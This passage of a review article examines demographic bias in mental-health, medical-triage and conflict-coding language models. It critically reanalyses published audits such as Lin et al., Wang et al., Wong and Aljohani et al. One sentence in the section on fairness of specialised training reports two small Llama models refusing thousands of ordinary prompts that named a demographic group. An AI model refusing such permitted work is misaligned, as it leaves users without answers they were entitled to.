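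All of this text comes from people who chose to write about their troubles online. To protect privacy, Ji and colleagues did not collect user profiles, so nobody knows how many of the writers were women, or Black, or over 60. *Mental-LLM* (2023), which fine-tuned general models on Reddit posts, did not compare performance between groups because its datasets also lacked demographic information.

Many labels come from the forum where a post appeared. The dataset that supplies about half of MentaLLaMA's examples has five labels, which correspond to five of the forums on which MentalBERT trained. Someone who asks the depression forum how to help a depressed brother may therefore count as depressed. The label "none" seems to correspond to a forum called "offmychest", so a desperate post there would count as healthy. ChatGPT agreed with fewer than 70% of the labels in another weakly labelled dataset.

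Other datasets rely on self-report. Researchers search for statements like "I was diagnosed with depression" and compare the people who made them with people who did not. *How Mental Health Self-Disclosure Becomes Visible* (2026) notes that such a label records something a person did on social media, not a verified diagnosis. The method also over-represents people who post a lot and are open about their health, and *Population-Level Profiling of DSM-5 Depressive Symptom Language Among Twitter Users* (2026) acknowledges this limitation in its own sample. If stigma makes one group less willing to disclose, more of its ill members end up in the comparison group, and a classifier learns to treat their language as healthy.

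Classifiers trained on substitutes for a diagnosis can look better than they are. *Employing Social Media to Improve Mental Health Outcomes* (2025) describes an experiment with three such substitutes. The resulting models did well on data similar to their training data and poorly on patients whose condition clinicians had assessed.

Models can also perform worse on posts from another platform. In *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing*, Pall and Yadav (2026) fine-tuned general and emotion-trained models on one collection of posts. The models' ability to rank cases (on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) fell from about 0.98 to between 0.60 and 0.69 on independent Reddit and Twitter posts. Some of that fall may come from the labels, because the new posts were labelled for emotions, which Pall and Yadav converted into conditions, for example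 anger into stress.

### A test built from the psychology of stigma

Lin, Njoo and colleagues (2022), in *Gendered Mental Health Stigma in Masked Language Models*, tested whether models associate mental illness with women or with men. Their first set of sentences follows a psychological theory of how people come to seek health care. Four templates describe having a condition ("___ has depression"), six describe wanting treatment ("___ is looking for a therapist for depression") and seven describe getting it ("___ takes medication for depression"). They put each of 11 common mental disorders into every template, masked the word for the person, and added up the probabilities the models gave to female words and to male words, including pronouns, names and nouns such as "mother".

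A model might favour women in any sentence about illness. The log-probability score in *Hurtful Words* accounts for this by dividing by a prior. Lin and colleagues instead repeated the test with 11 physical conditions, such as stroke and diabetes. Each cell below gives the average probability (%) of female words, then of male words. ClinicalLongformer is the long-document model trained on hospital notes.

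| Model and type of condition | Has it | Wants treatment | Gets treatment | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, mental | 31.8 / 20.4 | 29.6 / 16.9 | 34.4 / 19.1 | 32.1 / 18.6 |
| RoBERTa, physical | 22.3 / 23.4 | 20.6 / 14.8 | 26.4 / 22.1 | 23.4 / 19.8 |
| MentalRoBERTa, mental | 21.3 / 19.7 | 22.1 / 16.9 | 26.7 / 20.7 | 23.8 / 19.2 |
| MentalRoBERTa, physical | 20.0 / 25.3 | 23.0 / 20.6 | 26.9 / 27.4 | 23.9 / 24.5 |
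| ClinicalLongformer, mental | 7.5 / 10.0 | 11.7 / 15.3 | 9.3 / 15.2 | 9.7 / 14.0 |
| ClinicalLongformer, physical | 9.2 / 7.2 | 10.0 / 16.3 | 7.3 / 15.1 | 8.7 / 13.7 |

Training on mental-health forums reduced the lean towards women for mental-health conditions from about 13 points to 5. Part of this drop was a general shift towards men, since the lean towards women for physical conditions also fell, from 3.5 points to almost zero. The difference between the two leans, which is a better measure of a mental-health stereotype, fell from 9.9 points to 5.3. MentalRoBERTa also used more words that reveal no gender, such as "OP", Reddit's abbreviation for the person who started a discussion. ClinicalLongformer leaned towards men by about the same amount for both kinds of condition.

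Lin and colleagues emphasise that the gap between women and men widened in sentences about treatment, which matches many men's reluctance to seek help. In MentalRoBERTa, the gap grew from 1.6 points for having a disorder to 6.0 for getting treatment. But the figures for physical conditions moved towards women by at least as much in both RoBERTa and MentalRoBERTa, so the pattern is not specific to mental illness. It may come from the templates, several of which mention a therapist or psychiatrist even when the condition is pneumonia.

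The second set of sentences measures attitudes. Psychologists assess stigma with a questionnaire about Harry, a man with schizophrenia. Its 27 questions cover nine reactions, such as fear, pity and blame. Lin and colleagues turned the questions into statements like "I feel scared of a ___ with schizophrenia". If a model filled the gap with a gender-neutral word such as "friend", the software added another gap before that word to test whether the model would specify a gender.

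The table gives the female probability minus the male probability, in percentage points, for seven of the nine reactions. The results for BERT and MentalBERT appear only in the paper's appendix.

| Reaction | RoBERTa | MentalRoBERTa | BERT | MentalBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | −2.0 | +11.4 | −32.5 | −2.1 |
| Seeing the person as dangerous | −6.6 | +9.5 | −35.5 | −2.8 |
| Fear | −8.5 | +12.2 | −28.8 | −2.9 |
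| Blame | +1.0 | +3.4 | −1.1 | +0.4 |
| Pity | +4.8 | +2.5 | −23.9 | −9.8 |
| Willingness to help | +3.7 | +6.4 | −9.1 | +10.3 |
| Willingness to hire, house or travel with | +7.2 | +4.0 | −29.2 | −1.0 |

Lin and colleagues conclude that MentalRoBERTa directs more anger, blame and pity at women. The figures support this for anger and blame but not for pity, where RoBERTa's gap was larger. The biggest change was in fear, which leaned towards men in RoBERTa and, by a larger margin, towards women in MentalRoBERTa.

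Training on the forum posts shifted both general models in the same direction on anger, danger and fear. BERT started with a very strong lean towards men, so the shift brought it close to balance. RoBERTa started much nearer to balance, and the shift took it past that point. Whether the training reduced bias on these items therefore depends on the starting model as well as the text.

### Why a test of jobs and personality would miss this

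StereoSet's gender items cover jobs and character traits, but not illness or seeking help. A model could therefore score a perfect 50 on them and still predict that a person who sees a therapist is a woman.

The stigma also depends on the combination of gender and type of illness. MentalRoBERTa's lean towards women on anger was 11.4 points for mental disorders but only 1.9 for physical ones. A test that compares women with men without mentioning mental illness would not measure this difference. Neither would a test that looks only for prejudice against women, since one likely harm is that men's illness goes unnoticed.

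The right answer is as unclear here as it was for the clinical embeddings, because official diagnosis rates may understate illness in men. Lin and colleagues warn against using their test to choose a model, and did not check whether these associations affect a practical task.

### Signs of depression that depend on the group

Even a model with no stereotypes could fail some groups if they express depression differently. *Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media* (Aguirre, Harrigian and Dredze, 2021) examined two Twitter datasets, of 950 and 2,800 users. Half the users in each had disclosed a diagnosis of depression. Both datasets overrepresented women and white people relative to estimates of who on Twitter has depression, and the training portion of the smaller one had no Hispanic men.

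Aguirre and colleagues trained simple classifiers on word counts, topics and fixed embeddings. They combined Asian, Black and Hispanic users into one group because each group was small. In the smaller dataset, the F1 score was 0.41 for women of colour, compared with 0.77 for white women and 0.76 for men of colour. In the larger dataset, women of colour scored highest (0.91) and men of colour lowest (0.45), while white women scored 0.84 and white men 0.83.

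The same group came last in one dataset and first in the other, which is suspicious, especially as the datasets overlap. The groups were small, and another classifier had predicted everyone's race and gender from their tweets, with 82% to 83% accuracy in its own tests. F1 also depends on how many people in a group have the condition. The study is better evidence that performance varies between groups than that it is worse for any particular group.

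Making every group in the larger dataset the same size reduced the differences, mostly by making the classifier worse for everyone else. The score for men of colour rose only from 0.45 to 0.48, while the score for white women fell from 0.84 to 0.69.

The differences may be partly due to how often people use the word "I". Many studies have found that depressed people use more first-person pronouns, but Aguirre and colleagues found no such difference among people of colour in the smaller dataset or among men of colour in the larger one.

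Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024), in *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, tested this with better data. They recruited 868 Facebook users in the United States, half of them Black and half white, with similar ages and genders. The participants stated their own race and filled in a standard depression questionnaire, so the study did not depend on disclosure or guesswork. White participants used "I" more often if they were more depressed, but Black participants did not. Five kinds of negative language, including self-criticism and worthlessness, were also linked to depression only in white participants.

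Rai and colleagues then trained models to predict the questionnaire scores from posts, using one racial group at a time. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual scores:

| | Tested on white users | Tested on Black users |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on white users | 0.392 | 0.132 |
| Trained on Black users | 0.204 | 0.126 |

The models explain at most about 15% of the variation in depression scores among white users and less than 2% among Black users. With 434 people in each group, the gap in the first row is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the gap in the second row could be. Models that used BERT's embeddings showed the same pattern, with lower correlations throughout.

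A model trained only on Black users still did badly on Black users, even though collecting more posts from an underrepresented group is the usual remedy for this kind of failure. Rai and colleagues suggest that depression may not show in Black people's language, or may show in ways the study did not measure, such as tone of voice. De Freitas (2024), in *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, argues that the setting could be responsible, because Facebook posts are public and people who face prejudice may have more reason to keep their distress for private conversations. Anonymous forums might produce different results, but Rai and colleagues studied only Facebook.

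### Did specialised training make classifiers fairer?

In *Unveiling and Mitigating Bias in Mental Health Analysis with Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) ran the broadest comparison of general and specialised models. They added 60 identity labels, such as "Black female youth", to each test text from eight datasets and measured how much the rates of true and false positives varied with the label. Because every label is added to the same texts, different base rates can't create a gap. But like other counterfactual tests, this one can't detect differences in how people write, the problem Rai and colleagues found.

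The table averages the published gaps over the eight datasets. Lower is fairer.

| General model | Gap | Mental-health version | Gap | Datasets where the gap narrowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 24.9 | MentalBERT | 22.2 | 7 of 8 |
| RoBERTa | 19.6 | MentalRoBERTa | 17.8 | 7 of 8 |
| Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | 26.0 | MentaLLaMA | 29.3 | 2 of 8 |
| Llama 2 (13 billion) | 26.8 | MentaLLaMA | 28.8 | 3 of 8 |

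Continued pretraining on forum posts narrowed the gaps slightly, but fine-tuning Llama 2 on labelled examples widened them. Wang and colleagues write that specialised training can significantly reduce bias. However, starting from RoBERTa instead of BERT made a bigger difference than either round of forum training.

Most of the increase in MentaLLaMA's gap comes from one dataset of emails from cancer patients. On that dataset, the smaller version's gap rose from 10.2 to 27.7, although its F1 score improved from 74.9 to 90.6. Without the emails, the larger version's average gap is 29.5, almost the same as Llama 2's 29.3. The emails are also the only texts from health records, and MentaLLaMA's training data did not include health records.

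GPT-4's average gap was 23.9, smaller than MentaLLaMA's but larger than MentalRoBERTa's. Instructing GPT-4 to check its answers for bias reduced its gap on posts about stress from 38.2 to 31.6. Newer general models may be more consistent across groups. *HALF* (2025) reused two of the datasets and found that naming a group lowered GPT-4.1's F1 score by 1.7 to 2.8 points, depending on the group, so scores for different groups were within about a point of each other. However, two small Llama models refused to answer thousands of the prompts that named a group.

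Junias, Kini and Chaspari (2025) found larger gaps when they audited real people's speech. In *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection*, they fine-tuned MentalRoBERTa to detect depression in transcripts of clinical interviews with 189 people. Recall differed by 14 points between women and men. The difference was 7 points (81% for women and 74% for men) for GPT-4o-mini, which was given one labelled example and no fine-tuning. They did not test plain RoBERTa, so their results don't show whether training MentalRoBERTa on forum posts helped or hurt.

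MentalRoBERTa's recall gap was 25 points between Black and white participants and 71 points between Hispanic and white participants. The second figure is close to meaningless because only three Hispanic participants had depression. Junias and colleagues divided the participants into five parts, tested the model on each and averaged the results, so at least two parts contained no Hispanic participant with depression. If the software recorded recall for those parts as zero, the average would exaggerate the gap.

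## Medical chat models given the same patient with a different group label

A chat model can suggest a diagnosis, an urgency level or a treatment from a written description of a patient. Many recent tests of medical AI are therefore counterfactual tests that change only the patient's sex or race. They are easy to run because the tester supplies the group label, so no dataset has to record it. Deciding which changed answers are mistakes is harder, because a patient's sex or ancestry can be a good reason for a different diagnosis.

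### Building the test

*Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* (Wong, 2026) tested three chat models on one set of complaints: two weeks of headache that painkillers did not relieve, blurred vision, morning nausea and spots before the eyes. Only the last sentence of the prompt changed, for example from "I'm a 25-year-old man" to "I'm a 25-year-old woman". The models had to return a diagnosis, a severity score and one of three actions (emergency room, doctor's appointment or self-care). Chat models choose their words partly at random, so Wong ran each version 30 times and compared how often the models sent each patient to the emergency room.

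Other studies report a flip rate, the share of cases in which the answer changes with the label. Chance alone can make this rate high. If a model recommends the emergency room in 80% of runs whatever the patient's sex, one run for a man and one for a woman will disagree 32% of the time (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8).

Testers therefore need to know how often a model's answer changes when the prompt stays the same. This rate is called the noise floor. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, cite a study in which six clinical models changed their decisions in 2.5% to 23.7% of pairs of identical runs. In *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), their earlier audit of emergency triage, five proprietary models changed their answers 9.9% to 43.8% of the time when the patient's sex was changed. Noise alone could explain the lower end of that range. The direction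 of the changes is more informative, because noise should raise a patient's urgency rating as often as it lowers it.

### When a different answer is right

A model may be right to treat a man and a woman with abdominal pain differently, because only the woman might need a pregnancy test. Researchers have tried several ways to account for this.

One way to test for bias is to choose decisions that the group label should not affect. Poulain, Fayyaz and Beheshti (2024), in *Bias patterns in the application of LLMs for clinical decision support*, used cases written to be neutral in this way, such as deciding whether to give a patient pain relief after surgery. Another way is to set aside diagnoses for which the label obviously matters. Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *CLIMB*, separated out 3,116 diagnosis codes that apply only to women and 529 that apply only to men. They did not attempt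 this for ethnicity because they saw no way to draw up such a list without relying on stereotypes.

Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, assumed that triage, the decision about who is seen first, should not vary with sex or race. They wrote 12 versions of each real emergency patient's case, one for every combination of two sexes and six racial groups, which gave 2,280 scenarios. The models treated men and women differently, and the difference was larger in some racial groups than in others.

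They concede that sex could sometimes justify a different decision, but point out that the Emergency Severity Index, the five-level scale used in most American emergency departments, has no explicit demographic rules. This defence is only partly convincing, because nurses using the scale have to spot high-risk situations, and the risk behind a symptom can depend on sex. Assuming that the decision should stay the same for both sexes would therefore count a medically sound adjustment as bias.

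### Asking people to judge a medical model's answers

Researchers can also ask experts whether the answers should differ. Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases*, did this for Med-PaLM 2, Google's medically trained chat model. They assembled EquityMedQA, seven sets of questions designed to provoke biased answers:

| Content | Number |
|---|---|
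| Questions with openly or subtly biased premises | 182 |
| Questions about health inequalities, mostly in the United States | 300 |
| Questions people wrote after studying the model's past failures | 150 |
| Questions a language model wrote from the same kind of failures | 3,558 |
| Questions about tropical and infectious diseases | 106 |
| Pairs written by people that differ in identity or context | 123 |
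| Pairs written by a language model that differ in identity or context | 200 |

Physicians, health equity specialists and members of the public checked the answers for six faults, including information that is wrong for some groups, stereotyped language and failure to correct a prejudiced question. The equity specialists found bias in 12.6% of answers to the adversarial questions, which were designed to elicit it, and in 3.0% of answers to ordinary health questions.

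The two expert groups disagreed about how much bias there was, and the size of the disagreement depended on the questions:

| Questions | Physicians who saw bias | Equity specialists who saw bias |
|---|---|---|
| The adversarial sets together | 14.1% | 12.6% |
| A mixture of ordinary and adversarial questions | 7.8% | 22.0% |
| Pairs written by people | 12.7% | 18.3% |

On the mixed questions, members of the public reported more bias than either expert group, and younger people reported more than older people. Raters within the same group also often disagreed. The measured rate of bias therefore depends heavily on who the raters are and on whether a single report of bias is enough to count.

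For the paired questions, raters first judged whether the ideal answers would be the same. When they thought so, they saw more bias where Med-PaLM 2's answers differed. When they thought the ideal answers would differ, the similarity of the actual answers had no clear relationship to how biased they seemed. Equity specialists were also more likely than physicians to think that the ideal answers differed. Expert judgement is therefore least helpful where a difference might be justified.

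The raters also missed well-documented errors. Med-PaLM 2 repeated the myth that Black and white patients differ in skin thickness, and only one of five raters in each expert group flagged it. The model also recommended race-adjusted formulas for kidney function, although medical guidance has replaced them with newer formulas that do not adjust for race. Most raters did not report bias there either.

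Pfohl and colleagues compared Med-PaLM 2 with its predecessor and with answers written by physicians. They did not test a general model, so their results can't show what medical training contributed.

### Did medical training reduce the differences?

Studies comparing medical and general models do not consistently show that medical training reduces bias. *Addressing cognitive bias in medical language models* (Schmidgall, Harris and colleagues, 2024) introduced BiasMedQA, a well-known benchmark that tests models for reasoning errors that doctors make. Biased prompts cut diagnostic accuracy by 10% to 26%, but the benchmark does not measure how models treat different groups of patients.

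Poulain and colleagues tested five general models and three trained on medical or scientific text. In cases of chronic cancer pain, Palmyra-Med, a medical model, recommended pain relief to Hispanic women significantly more often than to four other groups. Meditron, which is Llama 2 with further training on medical papers and guidelines, recommended pain relief to Hispanic women less often in three other kinds of case. GPT-4 recommended it to them more often in cases of pain after surgery.

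These differences look like chance results. Eight combinations of race and sex give 28 pairs, and with five kinds of pain, each model had 140 comparisons. About seven would pass the 5% threshold even if the model ignored the label. The broader test across all eight groups showed no consistent bias, and referrals, scans and ratings of patients' pain did not differ significantly. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced the gaps on average, though it widened GPT-4's gaps for chronic cancer pain.

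Zhang, Hou and colleagues made closer comparisons, because they tested medical models alongside general models from the same family. Their intrinsic test gives a model the prompt "[diagnosis] is related to the name:" and records the probability of names typical of eight groups. For each diagnosis, the score is

(1/8) × Σ |s_g − μ| / μ

where s_g is the average probability of group g's names and μ is the mean over the groups. It is zero if every group's names are equally likely.

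Their extrinsic test used the records of 199 real patients, all white men with neither Medicare nor Medicaid. The researchers changed the sex, ethnicity or insurance in each record and measured the change in recall. Recall here is the share of the patient's actual diagnoses that the model found. The third column below is calculated from their published changes.

| Model | Name score | Recall for the original patients | Change in recall when the patient becomes a woman |
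|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral (7 billion parameters) | 0.29 | 23% | −3.5 points |
| BioMistral (medical) | 0.32 | 20% | −4.3 |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 0.77 | 26% | −0.4 |
| Meditron (medical) | 0.20 | 1% | +0.5 |
| Asclepius (medical) | 0.67 | 3% | −2.1 |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 0.36 | 34% | −1.1 |
| OpenBioLLM (medical) | 0.55 | 5% | −4.9 |

Zhang, Hou and colleagues conclude that the medical models are more sensitive to the patient's group. But none of the changes was statistically significant, and three of the four medical models found almost none of the diagnoses to begin with. OpenBioLLM's recall fell to nearly zero for women and for every non-white group, yet it rose when only the insurance changed. This pattern could arise if the model stops giving usable answers after a small edit, which would be a problem of reliability more than prejudice.

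Unlike the log-probability score in *Hurtful Words*, the name score does not correct for how likely each name is without a diagnosis. Llama 2 preferred male names for 99% of the diagnoses that only men can have, but it never preferred female names for those that only women can have, so much of its score probably reflects a general preference for male names.

A newer comparison covers MedGemma, Google's family of open medical models. Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, asked ten models to triage children on the five-level scale. They first gave the models each case without social details, then added a phrase about the child's race, language, insurance or circumstances. They told the models in the prompt to ignore such details. The table shows how often the triage level changed after a phrase about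 race or language. It leaves out one version of MedGemma, which gave the same answer in all five runs for only 3.7% of cases.

| Model | Real cases | Handbook cases |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion), fine-tuned on triage | 4.6% | 3.5% |
| MedLLaMA2 (7 billion, medical) | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| MedGemma (4 billion, medical) | 12.6% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 19.2% | 15.5% |
| Qwen2.5 (14 billion) | 22.8% | 11.4% |
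| MedGemma (27 billion, medical) | 40.5% | 29.4% |
| GPT-OSS (120 billion) | 52.8% | 26.3% |
| GPT-OSS (20 billion) | 57.7% | 27.3% |
| MedGemma (27 billion, text only, medical) | 71.7% | 74.6% |

Medical models were among both the most and least stable. The study did not include the ordinary Gemma models, so it can't show whether medical training caused MedGemma's instability. Fine-tuning on triage decisions did make Qwen more stable. The fine-tuned model still raised the urgency in every case when the researchers added that the child was having a seizure, so it had not merely learned to ignore added text.

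These figures measure how easily extra text changes a model's answers, not how the model treats one group compared with another. Adding "White" changed 15.9% of the unmodified 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers, and adding "Non-Hispanic Black" changed 19.0%. In both cases, changes towards less urgent care exceeded changes towards more urgent care by about two percentage points, so the net effect of race was close to zero.

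Language had a clearer effect. The same model raised the urgency in 17.1% of cases when the family needed an interpreter and in 4.8% when they spoke English. Aljohani and colleagues class language as irrelevant to urgency, though a nurse might argue for caution when a child's history is harder to obtain. The researchers accept that other details, such as arrival by ambulance or a recent hospital stay, may justify a change, and they left those out of their main measure of bias.

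### Pain treatment and the missing race effect

In *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) reviewed 24 studies published up to July 2024 and found that 22 reported bias in general models. They warn that studies that find no bias are less likely to be published.

Young and Matthews published such a negative result in November 2026. They tested 17 models on six cases of their own, and 14 of those models on the same 50 pain cases that Poulain and colleagues had used. Each patient appeared as a man or woman from one of four racial groups. Half the tests stated the group and half implied it through a name, because safety training might reduce bias only when the label is explicit. The researchers used several names per group so that they would not mistake the associations of one name for an effect of race.

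None of the 1,386 comparisons between a white man and another patient remained significant after correction for multiple testing across the whole study. On the 50 cases, 237 of 238 differences in rated pain were equivalent to zero within a margin of a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. The few differences that remained significant under a weaker correction within a single model favoured Black patients.

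The results for opioids are less precise. The first part of the study used only the six cases and could have missed a difference of about 20 percentage points. The study also used only one style of prompt. It is still much stronger evidence than a handful of uncorrected comparisons, and it suggests that the racial differences others found in GPT-2 and GPT-3 on these cases do not carry over to newer models. The choice of model made a far larger difference. The white male patient received the higher opioid dose in 6% of one model's responses and 93% of another's.

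### The same headache in a man and a woman

Wong's results show that a large difference can still appear when sex changes the likely diagnosis. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each model recommended the emergency room:

| Patient | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 25 | 23.3 | 96.7 | 66.7 |
| Woman, 25 | 0 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Man, 38 | 33.3 | 100 | 93.3 |
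| Woman, 38 | 0 | 100 | 73.3 |
| Sex not stated, 38 | 16.7 | 100 | 100 |
| Man, 65 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| Woman, 65 | 90 | 100 | 100 |

The models rated the symptoms as about equally severe in everyone. Wong attributes the gap to idiopathic intracranial hypertension, a build-up of pressure in the skull without a tumour or other known cause. It is five to nine times as common in women as in men and mostly affects women of childbearing age. Outpatient clinics usually manage it, so a model that gives this diagnosis may recommend an appointment instead of the emergency room, which models recommend for a suspected tumour. That would also explain why the gap disappears at 65.

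The explanation fits Gemini best. It gave this diagnosis to every 38-year-old woman and to 27% of the men of that age. Claude, however, mentioned the condition for every 25-year-old of either sex. According to Wong, the difference was that Claude also listed a possible tumour or other mass in 96.7% of the runs for 25-year-old men. Claude diagnosed most of the 38-year-old women with the condition and still sent them all to the emergency room, so the diagnosis alone does not determine how urgently the model responds.

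Wong's main argument is that sex can change the probable cause of a patient's symptoms without changing how soon the patient needs to be seen. Suppose that, in one town, a tumour causes these symptoms in 10 young men and 10 young women, and intracranial hypertension causes them in 5 men and 40 women. The chance of a tumour is then 67% for a man with the symptoms and 20% for a woman, so a model is right to give the women a different most likely diagnosis. But if it sends only the men to the emergency room, all 10 women with tumours have to wait. The other 40 may be at risk too, because untreated intracranial hypertension can permanently damage sight.

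The argument is persuasive, but clinicians in the study did not judge which patients belonged in the emergency room. Many of the answers recommending a "doctor's appointment" for women also called for prompt or urgent assessment, which the three categories did not capture. Running one prompt 30 times measures a model's response to that prompt very well, but it doesn't show how often the problem arises across patients. The gap between 6.7% and 96.7% is the largest of nine comparisons, four of which were significant.

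### A small gap in favour of Black patients

In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) studied teams of models. Five copies of one model triaged a real emergency patient independently, saw some or all of each other's answers over two rounds, and passed their decisions to a final step that chose the team's answer. The researchers used 120 cases, five models and four patterns of communication, and ran each combination of model and pattern three times. In 57 of the 60 runs, the teams rated the patients as more urgent on average when they were labelled Black than when they were labelled white. In the other three, the averages were equal.

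The direction of the gap is consistent, but all 60 runs used the same 120 patients, so they are not 60 independent pieces of evidence. The gap is small, averaging at most 0.069 of a triage level, which is equivalent to about seven patients in every 100 moving up one level because of the label. By comparison, the single models' answers differed from the triage levels in the hospital's records by an average of 0.71 to 1.04 levels. MedGemma, one of the five models, had a gap in the middle of the range.

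Wang, Wang and Yang say that every model had at least one communication pattern that amplified its bias, but some of the increases are tiny. The bias of one team of Qwen models rose from 0.044 to 0.047, or about one extra patient in 360. The evidence is stronger that discussion did not remove a bias that all the members shared.

They argue that the gap is a harm, even though it favours a group that has often received worse care, because care should depend on what patients need. Emergency staff and beds are limited, so moving one patient up the queue moves others down, and unnecessary tests carry risks.

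However, *EQUITRIAGE* cites a matched comparison in which human staff gave Black patients less urgent triage levels and longer waits than white patients, so a model that rates Black patients as slightly more urgent might offset some of that disparity. The benchmark is also uncertain because nurses assigned the recorded triage levels. If they underestimated the urgency of some Black patients' cases, a model that corrected the error would appear to overestimate urgency.

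But the models could not tell which patients a nurse had underestimated. They responded to the patient's stated race, which does not seem to have carried useful information. When the researchers removed race from every model's input, the gap necessarily vanished, and average accuracy changed by no more than 0.04 of a level on the 60 cases where they could check it. The gap is therefore hard to justify medically, though its likely effect on patients is much smaller than that of the models' ordinary mistakes.

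Removing race only at the final step changed the gap by no more than about 0.02, because the earlier decisions already reflected the patient's race. Adding an instruction to be fair at that step was no more effective. Telling every model to set aside stereotypes widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and communication pattern.

### Stigmatising details and what happened to the patient

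Jarrett and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-grounded effect of clinically stigmatizing information on large language model emergency triage prioritization*, checked triage decisions against what later happened to the patients, rather than against nurses' ratings or an assumption about what should matter. As Alexander (2026) explains in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*, they took real records from two American hospitals and paired patients who looked equally ill on arrival, only one of whom later deteriorated. The models chose which patient in each pair should be seen first. The researchers then added one detail to the record of the patient who would get worse.

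When the records were neutral, the models picked the right patient well above chance. Describing that patient as a frequent visitor to the emergency department reversed the choice in up to 9.4% of comparisons and had some harmful effect in every model and dataset. Mentioning a history of psychiatric emergencies reversed it in up to 9.5%. Stigmatising wording was 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points more harmful than a neutral description of the same history. Race, language and insurance had no consistent harmful effect across the study's 221,556 comparisons.

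The effect of wording is the clearest evidence of bias here because the medical content stays the same. The effect of the history itself is harder to interpret because the researchers added it to patients they knew would deteriorate. Any detail that lowered a patient's priority would therefore count as harmful, even one that usually indicates lower risk. A hospital would also need to know how often the same detail corrects a wrong choice when it belongs to the other patient.

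The effect can also depend on the task. In the children's triage study by Aljohani and colleagues, the unmodified 7-billion-parameter Qwen model rated one child at a time rather than choosing between two patients. A psychiatric history made it raise the urgency in 14.2% of cases and lower it in 1.7%.

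## Models that classify armed conflict from news reports

Political scientists turn news reports into data by recording who attacked whom, where and how. People used to do all of this by hand, and classifiers now do some of it. Bias in these classifiers can affect groups that bias tests of medical models don't compare, such as soldiers and rebels. For example, a classifier might record a massacre by an army as a battle.

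### ConfliBERT

Hu and colleagues built ConfliBERT from 33.7 GB of text, or about seven billion words. More than half came from 35 news organisations that publish in English. The rest came from newswire archives, Wikipedia, United Nations agencies, human rights groups and the US State Department. The researchers used website tags and about 500 search patterns to pick out relevant news. One pattern removed stories about goals, because sports reports also use words such as "attack", "shot" and "defeat".

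Hu and colleagues trained some versions of ConfliBERT by continuing BERT's training and others from scratch with a new vocabulary. BERT splits "separatists" into four pieces, while the new vocabulary contains the whole word and the names of armed groups such as Boko Haram. The versions trained from scratch did slightly better on 13 of the 18 tasks. The tasks included finding stories about protests, sorting terrorist attacks by type and picking out the names of victims and perpetrators. The gains over BERT were often only a point or two, but much larger when there were few labelled examples. With 88 examples of terrorist attacks, ConfliBERT trained from scratch had an F1 score of 69%, against 55% for BERT.

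These scores are averages over a test set. One dataset contains reports about the police during the 2002 violence between Hindus and Muslims in Gujarat, and the task is to identify whether officers killed people, arrested them or failed to act. A single score for that task can't show whether a model misses police violence against Muslims more often than against Hindus. Hu and colleagues warn in the model's documentation that the model may have inherited biases from its training text, and they leave users to evaluate its fairness.

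Researchers still use ConfliBERT. *Inference and Fine-Tuning with 'ConfliBERT' Conflict Text Models* (r-universe, 2026) describes a package for running it in R, a programming language popular with social scientists. Osorio's *Revamping ConfliBERT. A Pre-Trained Language Model for Political Conflict and Violence* (2026) presents a successor, ConfliBERT 2.0, which works in English and Spanish, was trained on four times as much text and can process passages eight times as long. Osorio reports that it outperforms the original and several general models.

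### Is a specialised model still worth using?

*Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (Meher, 2026) compared ConfliBERT with ModernBERT, a newer general model of similar size. Both were fine-tuned on attacks from before 2017 in the Global Terrorism Database and tested on later ones. ConfliBERT got every label right for 79.3% of attacks, compared with 75.5% for ModernBERT.

The overall difference is small, but it varies a lot by type of attack. The last two columns below are calculated from Meher's counts.

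| Type of attack | Share of test labels | Found by ConfliBERT | Found by ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombing | 35.9% | 97% | 95% |
| Armed assault | 25.5% | 74% | 78% |
| Kidnapping | 8.7% | 88% | 92% |
| Assassination | 7.4% | 74% | 58% |
| Unarmed assault | 0.8% | 60% | 34% |
| Hostage-taking behind barricades | 0.6% | 37% | 15% |
| Hijacking | 0.4% | 64% | 26% |

Meher concludes that the difference lies almost entirely in attack types that make up less than 2% of attacks. This conclusion leaves out assassinations, which are not rare and which ModernBERT missed far more often.

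Uneven recall across types of attack can create a bias between armed groups even if the model ignores who carried out each attack. Suppose one rebel movement mostly plants bombs and another mostly assassinates officials. A researcher who used ModernBERT to count attacks would find nearly all the bombings but little more than half the assassinations, and could wrongly conclude that the second movement was much less active.

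Meher also tested general models on 2,000 of the attacks, without fine-tuning or examples in the prompt. Gemini 3 Flash labelled 65.9% correctly, Claude Haiku 4.5 61.0% and DeepSeek V3.2 56.5%, compared with 79.7% for ConfliBERT. These were not the strongest models of 2026, and better prompts would probably have helped. Still, given these results, a researcher with thousands of labelled events might prefer a small fine-tuned model.

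### Uneven news coverage

News organisations report some conflicts in far more detail than others, which affects both the text used to train a classifier and the labels researchers use to test it.

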